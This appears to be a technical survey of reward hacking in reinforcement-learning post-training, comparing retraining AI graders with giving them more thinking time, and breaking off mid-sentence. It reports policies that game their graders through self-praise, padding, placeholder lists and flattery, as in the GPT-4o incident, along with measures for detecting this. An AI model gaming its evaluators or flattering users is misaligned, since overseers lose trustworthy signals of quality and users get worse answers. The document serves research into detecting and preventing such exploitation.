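# Retraining AI Graders During Training Compared with Giving Them More Thinking Time

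## Why trained models exploit their graders, and two ways to respond

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the grader can be a short program that compares two numbers. No such program can check medical advice or an essay, so the grader for these is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. An exploit is a kind of answer that the grader scores much higher than its quality deserves. The optimiser uses only the score, so it reinforces exploits as readily as good answers.

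Developers have two broad remedies. They can change the grader during training so that it stops rewarding the exploits the policy has found, or they can leave the grader as it is and let it reason for longer before each verdict.

The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its chat model GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert recounts how a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users preferred it in A/B tests. Expert testers had reported that something felt off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery.

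### The training loop

At each training step, the policy samples several answers to every prompt in a batch, and the grader scores them. The optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next step starts from the changed policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt and ran up to 1,200 steps.

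Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The optimiser raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, so only score differences within the group affect training.

An exploit can spread without the policy having any concept of the grader. If one answer in eight happens to praise itself and the grader rewards self-praise, that answer gets too high an advantage, and training makes self-praise slightly more common in the next batch. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer showed one chosen feature, such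 as particular words or self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the result. In six of eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The exploit took hold at different points in these runs, from step 68 to step 478. It took hold sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, because training then reinforced both together. It never took hold in the other two runs, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the feature. On a health benchmark, the policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

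As training proceeds, the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Developers measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they take the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, and average this over the policy's own answers. Many developers also subtract a charge for drift, the KL penalty, from the grader's score. In the version that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use, the policy trains on

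R(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where R(x, y) is the grader's score for answer y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities of that answer under the policy and the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Kinds of grader

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts graders by what they output. A rule-based checker returns pass or fail. A reward model takes the prompt and the answer and returns a single number, with no written reasoning. A generative grader writes text, often a critique, and the score comes from that text. Some graders score the whole answer, and others score each step of its reasoning.

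To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The labels come from the label source, meaning the humans or the stronger model whose judgments train or correct the grader. The usual fitting rule treats the probability that the label source prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that A wins. Only differences between scores matter here too.

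A language-model judge can work without such fitting, though it is often given some. It reads a prompt containing the question, the answer and grading instructions, then returns a verdict. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first, and the number of tokens in that reasoning, called thinking tokens, is the usual measure of how much computation the verdict took.

A rubric lists weighted criteria for judging answers to one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward by adding the weights of the criteria met and dividing by the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the criteria worth 5 and 2 scores 0.7.

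### Overoptimisation

Early in a run, the grader's score and the true quality of the answers usually rise together. Later, the score may keep rising while quality falls, because the score is an imperfect measure of quality. This is called overoptimisation. Lambert points out that it differs from overfitting because the policy's score also rises on prompts outside the training set.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of the curve. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Each policy then trained against one of the small models, while the large model tracked the policy's true quality. The large model was therefore both the source of the labels and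 the reference judge, meaning a stronger judge that stands in for true quality and never supplies the training reward.

For reinforcement learning, true quality followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d), with d = √KL

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. R(d) is the policy's average true score, measured in standard deviations of the reference judge's scores, with the starting policy at zero. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain declines. In these experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β shrank as the reward model grew.

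With natural logarithms and the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1) = e, or about 2.72.

| d | KL divergence | True quality R(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At d = 7.39 the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. But the grader's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the policy getting worse.

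The formula is an empirical fit, and it probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits well for methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models and warned that the pattern might break once policies could actively manipulate their graders. Newer models still show the rise and fall. In the 2026 judge experiments of Liu and colleagues, most policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended with the top mark of 9 from their own judge, while their marks from the reference judge had dropped. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the drop but did not prevent it.

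A KL penalty does not solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping the run early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but its true quality at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it brought no improvement, and overoptimisation still occurred when they added it.

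### Changing the grader, or letting it think longer

If limiting how far the policy moves only stops it earlier on the curve, the remaining option is to improve the grader. A grader's verdict depends on its weights, the criteria and instructions it applies, and the tokens it generates before deciding. Refreshing changes the weights or criteria during training in response to the policy's recent answers. More thinking keeps the weights and criteria fixed and uses more tokens to grade each answer, either in one longer chain of reasoning or in several verdicts combined by a fixed rule. Using a grader that was trained before the run to reason at length still counts as more thinking if the grader stays unchanged during the run.

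Wolf and colleagues describe refreshing a reward model as a cycle. Developers sample answers from the current policy, have the label source compare them, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy against the new version. This gives the reward model examples of the kinds of answers the policy now produces. For a judge with a rubric, refreshing can mean adding just one criterion, such as one that deducts marks for self-praise.

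Both responses have had some success. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining the grader between rounds reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues got policies that scored higher with the reference judge when the training judge reasoned for longer, though in the most striking case the policy earned those scores with answers that exploited the reference judge too. Retraining usually brings in judgments from outside the grader, whereas longer thinking can only make better use of what the grader already has.

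### Three sources of grader error

Which response helps should depend on why the grader errs. Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues suggest splitting the bias in two, since some errors came from careless checking and others from what the rubric left out. Errors would then have three sources: random slips, too little checking, and wrong or missing knowledge of what counts as good. If this analysis is right, longer thinking should help most with the first two, and only retraining the grader should be able to correct the third. The analysis still needs to be checked against evidence from actual training runs.

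A random slip is a wrong verdict that the same grader would probably not repeat on a second reading. Slips weaken the reward but don't push the model toward any particular kind of bad answer. Suppose a judge scores each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and errs at random 20% of the time. Good answers then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, so good answers still earn more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

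Gao and colleagues analyzed a related case in which the grader's score is true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, true quality rises by a constant fraction of a point for each point gained in score (four-fifths, when the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality). Because true quality never falls in this case, such noise cannot explain the downward half of the curve. Gao and colleagues attribute that decline mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

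More thinking has a simple remedy for slips, which is to ask several times and take the majority. With five verdicts the majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. Now suppose that the judge errs on the same fifth of the answers every time. All five verdicts share the error, and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, at five times the cost. Training then makes matters worse. The 20% describes a fixed set of answers, and the policy shifts towards whichever of them the judge overrates.

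Refreshing could make a grader steadier too, but it is a roundabout way to get what repeated verdicts provide directly.

Some grading errors come from **too little checking**, where the grader has the right standard but fails to apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three of their reference judges rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a passage that was only related or on topic. A judge that checked each part of a criterion against the answer's wording might catch many of these errors, so more thinking could in principle correct them. Retraining the grader could also correct them, if the new labels count half-met criteria as failures and the grader generalises from them. A stronger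 judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. This is consistent with more careful checking reducing them, but the two judges were different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking time.

**Wrong or missing knowledge.** If a rubric has no criterion against padding, a judge that sticks to the rubric has no basis for deducting points for it, however long it deliberates. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this effect even with their stronger training judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model, because the trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Longer reasoning might still help a judge with looser instructions to recall relevant knowledge that it would miss in a quick verdict. Otherwise the missing standard has to come from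 outside the judge, which is the argument for refreshing.

New labels have diminishing returns, though. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper bound on the gain in true quality that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. When labels are the limiting factor, squaring their number raises the bound by only about 40%. Tests with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted growth, although they selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy. The theory also assumes that earlier results don't influence which pairs are labeled. Refreshing breaks this assumption when it draws pairs from the latest policy, so it may get more out of each label, but the paper leaves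 that case open.

All of this assumes the source of the labels is reliable, which is not always true. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. With GPT-4o, the ratings came from users, and a grader retrained on more of them would probably have kept rewarding flattery.

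## How to measure whether a grader is being exploited

A grader's own score cannot reveal the exploits it overrates. Finding them requires a separate evaluation of the same answers, usually by a reference judge or a panel of judges.

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that the policy will not train on. Every 20 to 50 steps, the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and has it answer those prompts. The training grader and the reference judge score the same answers with the same rubric, and the developer plots both scores against training steps. If both scores rise together, the policy is probably improving. If the grader's score keeps rising while the reference judge's levels off or falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the grader.

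Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed this procedure while training an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy's answers to 1,000 hard questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Sonnet was too expensive to grade every training answer, at about 20 times the cost per token. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, with science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

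The direction of the two curves is better evidence of exploitation than the distance between them. A reference judge that is stricter than the grader lowers every checkpoint's score by about the same amount, which creates a gap but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. This reasoning fails if the reference judge's errors change along with the policy. For example, a judge biased against long answers would lower a policy's score as its answers grew longer, even if they also grew more useful. Yang and colleagues therefore examined the answers as well. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran to the maximum length.

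### Three measures of exploitation

The simplest measure is the gap, which is the training grader's average score minus the reference judge's. In the medical run it grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the grader marks as met and the reference judge marks as not met. Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate, which covers only the criteria that the grader has started to credit since the previous checkpoint:

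exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that every reference judge rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

An invented example shows how the three differ. A rubric for a question about a sprained ankle has six criteria with a total weight of 10. The table gives the verdicts on the policy's answers at two checkpoints. The reference judges all agree with one another.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader, step 100 | Reference, step 100 | Grader, step 125 | Reference, step 125 |
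|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises rest and elevation | 3 | met | met | met | met |
| Lists signs of a fracture | 2 | no | no | met | met |
| Names a painkiller and its maximum dose | 2 | no | no | met | no |
| Explains why to avoid heat at first | 1 | no | no | met | no |
| Uses plain language | 1 | met | no | met | no |
| Says when to start walking again | 1 | no | no | no | no |

At step 100 the grader awards 0.4 and the reference judges award 0.3, a gap of 0.1. By step 125 the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the gap is 0.4. The overclaim fraction rises from one criterion in six to three in six. Between the two checkpoints, the grader starts to credit three criteria with a combined weight of 5. The reference judges reject two of them, the dose and the advice on heat, which together weigh 3. The exploitation rate is therefore 3/5, or 60%. The plain-language criterion doesn't count toward this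 rate because the grader was already wrongly crediting it at step 100.

Each measure has a weakness. In the gap, a wrongly failed criterion cancels out a wrongly passed one of equal weight. This hardly mattered for Yang and colleagues, whose grader wrongly failed at most 3.1% of criteria. The overclaim fraction includes mistakes that the grader was already making before training. The exploitation rate leaves those out, but it can rise without more wrong credits if the policy runs out of criteria that it can learn to actually meet. The rate also counts a criterion as new every time an inconsistent grader switches from "not met" back to "met". Reporting the number of wrong credits alongside the rate guards against both problems.

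### A weak and a strong grader compared

Mahmoud and colleagues used these tools to compare two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy four times, once with each grader on medical prompts and once with each on science prompts. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Before training, the team measured each grader's static agreement, which is how often it matched the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy. During training, they measured the exploitation rate on 300 test prompts every 25 steps.

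| Subject and grader | Static agreement | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, exploits made up a growing share of what the medical policy learned. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the same increase of about 25 points.

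The medical policy trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, also peaked sooner. On a 1,000-question sample of HealthBench, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Someone watching only GPT-4o-mini's own scores would have had no reason to stop training early, since those scores peaked at or next to the final checkpoint.

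Even with the strong grader, the panel rejected 15–28% of newly credited criteria, though some of those rejections may be the panel's own errors. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the graders agreed with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a 100-point score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 and 80.3. Because these scores are so close, either could be wrong when the two disagree. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is firmer, as it scored only 76.3 and 74.5. However, the experts had labelled answers from older models, so this comparison does not show how reliable the panel was on answers from the trained policies.

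The experiment shows that a better grader is harder to exploit, but it doesn't show how longer thinking would affect this. GPT-OSS-120B is a different model from GPT-4o-mini and costs substantially more to run. Both received the same grading instructions, and no run varied how long either model reasoned. Each configuration also had only one run.

A reference judge that scores only against the rubric can also miss damage. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The stronger grader still helped, because medical answers judged without the rubric fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale of overall quality, compared with 2.26 under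 the weak grader. A sound test therefore has the reference judge score answers both with and without the rubric.

Frequent panel verdicts are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then compares the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each run, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the signal only measures progress toward the rubric, so it probably misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

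### Graders tested against an exact checker

A reference judge only estimates the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removed that uncertainty by using a task where the quality of an answer can be computed. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. A program could check all 124,416 possible requests and list the smallest sets of features that determined each decision. An explanation scored well if it cited the features in one of these sets and few others.

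The team then built graders with known faults and trained the policy for 150 steps against each one, while the exact checker also scored every answer. Before training, they tested the graders on specially written explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with every feature. From the results they calculated a selection error, the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The policy's true quality started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

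| Fault in the grader | Selection error | Average over-scoring | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact checker) | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.821 |
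| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.641 |
| Lacks one access rule ("stale policy") | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Relies on a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited two of these graders by padding its answers with unneeded features. Citing every feature always settles the decision and never leaves out a relevant one, so neither grader could detect the extra ones. In one run against the first of the two, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. Word counts fell slightly, so a check on answer length would have missed the exploit.

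The grader that checked only the decision word didn't produce padding. It gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no score differences to learn from. Random misreading didn't produce padding either, but at a 15% rate it pushed true quality below its starting level, whereas a simple model of independent noise predicts that true quality never falls. On a plot, this wouldn't look like exploitation, because the noisy grader's own score ended up below the true one.

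In the "stale policy" condition, "policy" means the access rules, and the grader's copy of them lacked one rule. The condition doesn't test a grader that has fallen behind the model in training, so the lack of harm is not an argument against retraining the grader.

Selection error alone did not separate the exploited graders from the noisy ones, since 15% misreading produced about as much of it as the faults that led to padding. Unlike the noisy graders, the exploited ones scored answers too high on average, and they did so for a behaviour the policy could easily adopt. Per unit of ranking error that reached the policy, over-scoring graders did 2.3 times as much damage as under-scoring ones. A second implementation put the ratio at 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, which supports the direction more than the size. The grader that checked only whether the features settled the decision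 lowered true quality by about 0.22 points in the original set-up, but by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten replication runs. All of these results come from small models on one narrow kind of task.

### Why the error rate is not enough

Static agreement counts every mistake equally. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether it should. They kept the number of grader errors constant and varied only which wrong answers the grader accepted. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 102,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong two-digit answer. The conditions ranged from a different wrong answer for each problem to a single wrong answer shared by all 64.

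Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. With separate wrong answers, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97%. With a single shared wrong answer, accuracy was 84% and the share averaged 16% across ten runs. Those runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so it isn't clear that exploitation grew at this learning rate. At three times that learning rate, exploitation grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

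This happens because the policy uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 97 as the answer to only one problem. Rewarding 97 there makes it slightly more likely on the other problems too, but the grader rejects it on those, which pushes its probability back down. If the grader accepts 97 on every problem, nothing pushes it down. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the error no longer mattered.

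This affects how to repair a grader. Li and colleagues started from a model that produced both kinds of wrong answer and compared two fixes, one removing the shared error and the other the 64 separate ones. Both fixes removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers, so they would have scored the same on a test of static agreement. After training, the policy was more accurate with the first fix than with the second, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The grader's own score was at least 0.973 in every case. Most of the 8-point difference probably came from how often the model already gave each wrong answer, with shared weights adding little.

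The experiment used deliberately planted errors in a setting far removed from a language model writing essays, but rubric graders may have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A policy could satisfy them all by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest says. Developers auditing a grader should therefore look for mistakes that recur across prompts and that the policy already tends to trigger.

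### What a fair comparison must hold equal

None of these four studies compares retraining a grader with giving it more thinking time. A direct comparison would need to hold five things equal.

Both arms should start with the same grader weights, rubric and instructions. One arm updates the grader during the run, while the other leaves it fixed but gives it more thinking tokens. A third arm that does neither would show the effect of each change. If the thinking arm used a different model, the result would have the same ambiguity as the comparison between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B.

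The label source is harder to equalise, because refreshing the grader brings in new judgments and longer thinking does not. If those judgments come from a stronger model, an improvement might come mostly from that model's knowledge rather than the timing of the updates. One solution is to give the thinking arm's grader the same number of labels from the same source before the run starts, using answers from the untrained policy. Any remaining advantage for refreshing would then come from labelling the policy's latest answers.

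Total compute has to include the thinking tokens for every verdict in one arm of the experiment and all labelling and retraining in the other. Otherwise the experiment may only show that the grader that uses more compute is better. If humans provide the labels, their cost has to be converted into an equivalent amount of compute.

The amount of policy training matters because exploitation grows with it. Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. With half the criteria left out, the medical policy's best reference score was 31.5%, almost the same as the 31.2% without the remedy. The benefit appeared later, between steps 400 and 600, when the medical policy averaged 30.1% with the remedy and 28.2% without it, and the science policy averaged 57.4% and 50.4%. Comparing only the best checkpoints would have hidden most of this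 benefit, and comparing runs of different lengths would have confused it with the effect of training time.

Matching step counts is not quite enough, because a policy can also avoid exploits by learning very little. Comparing the arms at equal KL divergence also helps, as does checking that both are still improving on the training task. The optimiser settings need to match too. With 15% random misreading, the policy in the access-rule experiment ended at a true quality of 0.678. Under an earlier recipe, with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no cap on update size, it fell to 0.083, though that figure comes from only eight test requests.

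The reference judge must also be independent of both arms. If it supplies the labels used to refresh the grader, the refreshed grader learns to imitate the judge that will evaluate the policy, which gives that arm an unfair advantage. A judge from the same model family as the thinking grader could favour that grader's arm, because the two may share blind spots. Even an independent judge can be fooled, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so human experts should check a sample of its verdicts.

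Both arms also need several runs. The 2% to 56% spread in the multiplication experiment came from ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and Yang and colleagues did the same for all but one.

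## Retraining the reward model between rounds of training

Developers who retrain a reward model usually do so in rounds, a procedure called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to every prompt in a set, and the labeler picks the better one. The developer retrains the reward model on these comparisons, often together with those from earlier rounds, then keeps it fixed while training the policy against it for the rest of the round.

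The answers in the first round come from the starting model, so a run that stops after that round is ordinary training with a frozen reward model.

Later rounds can add labels on the policy's exploits, but a comparison reveals an exploit only if the two answers differ in how much they use it. If the policy ends every answer with the same paragraph of self-praise, the label on a pair of its answers provides no information about the self-praise. A policy's answers usually vary enough to leave some contrast, and a developer can create more by pairing new answers with older ones.

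### From frozen to updated reward models

Evidence against keeping the reward model fixed during training predates chat models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on robotics tasks and Atari games, using a reward predictor fitted to people's comparisons of short clips of the agents' behaviour. The team normally collected comparisons throughout training, and a variant in which they collected them all at the start performed poorly. The agent met different situations as it learned, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to behaviour the team called bizarre. They concluded that people need to give feedback during training rather than once beforehand.

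Wolf and colleagues trace the use of rounds for language models to Bai and colleagues, who trained a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022. Their reward models had become unreliable among high-scoring answers, where training data was scarce. Comparisons collected from newer policies added some of the missing data. Bai and colleagues restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model in each round.

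The InternLM2 Technical Report, a 2024 paper on a family of chat models, describes a quicker kind of retraining that patches one exploit at a time. After each round, the developers looked for signs of exploitation and built comparisons from answers that the policy had written early and late in that round, which supplied the contrast that two late answers might lack. They reported that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to make the reward model much less vulnerable to that exploit.

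The reward model's main training set was far larger, with up to 2.4 million comparisons. Small patches may work because an exploit is a recurring pattern, so every pair in the patch trains the reward model against the same pattern. This would fit the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, where removing one shared error helped more than removing 64 separate ones. But a patch depends on somebody noticing the exploit, and it doesn't protect against exploits that look like good answers.

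InternLM2's developers therefore ran a slower process alongside the patches. Professional annotators compared answers from the starting model, the early policies and the late ones to make the reward model more reliable among high-scoring answers in general. Annotation took so long that a round could begin before any human had labelled the newest policy's answers. The developers ran three rounds and partly credited this process for the stability of their training. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it is their own judgement of a large training run in which many other settings also mattered.

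### A controlled test over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran a controlled study of overoptimisation across rounds. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating training on human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers and also measured true quality, as the large model did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

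In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the 7-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs. The team trained a new reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the training reward model and the reference judge. They ran each configuration for four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that had four seeds.

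The most successful configuration trained each new reward model on all comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. With each round, the gap between the training score and the true score narrowed, and the policy reached a higher true score for the same KL divergence. In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at those KL divergences. Most of the improvement had occurred by the third round.

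Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Average scores partly hid it, because two graders can give the same average while rating different answers as excellent, and the highest-scoring answers influence training most. So the team also compared the full spread of scores from the two graders, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. This distance was smallest when the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data. In all four rounds, it grew again as the policy moved beyond that data, and it grew fastest in the first round.

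### What to carry over from earlier rounds

A developer who trains in rounds has to decide what to do with the comparisons, reward models and policies from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues varied each in turn.

They tried retraining the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on a constant-size sample from all rounds, and on all the comparisons pooled together. Pooling worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons, four times as many as either alternative. Its advantage may come largely from the extra data, since Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels reduce overoptimisation.

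The version that kept only the latest comparisons gives cleaner evidence for refreshing. In the fourth round, its reward model learned from the same number of comparisons as in the first, and its policy started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. The difference was that the labelled answers came from a trained policy instead of the starting model. True quality held up much better than in the first round, which suggests that labels on recent answers are more useful than the same number of labels on old ones, though this configuration had only four seeds.

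Even so, the developer had to collect 3,000 earlier labels to produce that fourth-round policy. A fair comparison would require collecting all 4,000 labels on the starting model's answers and training once. Without it, the study shows only that four rounds beat a single round with a quarter of the labels. It doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if both methods used the same number of labels.

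The simplest choice is to use only the newest reward model. The team also tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of their scores, and averaging their weights to make a single model. Taking the lowest score should make exploitation harder, because an answer then needs a wrongly high score from every reward model. With 70 million parameters, the combinations gave little improvement over the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to the results from pooling the data, but both require the developer to run every past reward model on every answer.

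The choice of starting policy mattered most when an earlier round had gone wrong. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the safest option. It discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds, good or bad, and keeps only the improved reward model. This also limits how much the policy can gain, since every round starts from the same model.

Continuing from the latest policy did worst. Those runs overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Runs improved every round when they chose comparisons the same way but restarted the policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy still sometimes produces, so a better reward model can do little to improve a policy that nearly always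 writes the same kind of answer.

A compromise is to start each round from a blend of weights:

start of round k = (1 − η) × (start of round k − 1) + η × (end of round k − 1)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1, and η = 1 means continuing from the latest policy. Results from blending improved steadily over the rounds, particularly with the larger reward model, but they never matched those from restarting, and blending could not repair runs that had overoptimised badly. A developer who wants to keep a policy's progress would therefore do better to stop each round before true quality falls than to rely on retraining with the next reward model to restore it.

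These results come from models far smaller than any in commercial use. The labels were also correct by construction, because the 7-billion-parameter model that supplied them defined the true quality used to judge the policy. The experiment therefore did not test how well retraining works when human labellers reward the policy's exploits, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery.

### How retraining can backfire

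Repeated rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a stable reward model, one that would not change if it were retrained on the resulting policy's answers. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, which is often not true in reinforcement learning.

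*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining the reward model can lead the policy to a bad end point. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so each change to the policy also changes the reward model that will later grade it. Ordinary training ignores this effect on the reward model.

To separate the two effects, let θ stand for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's weights. Two quantities depend on both:

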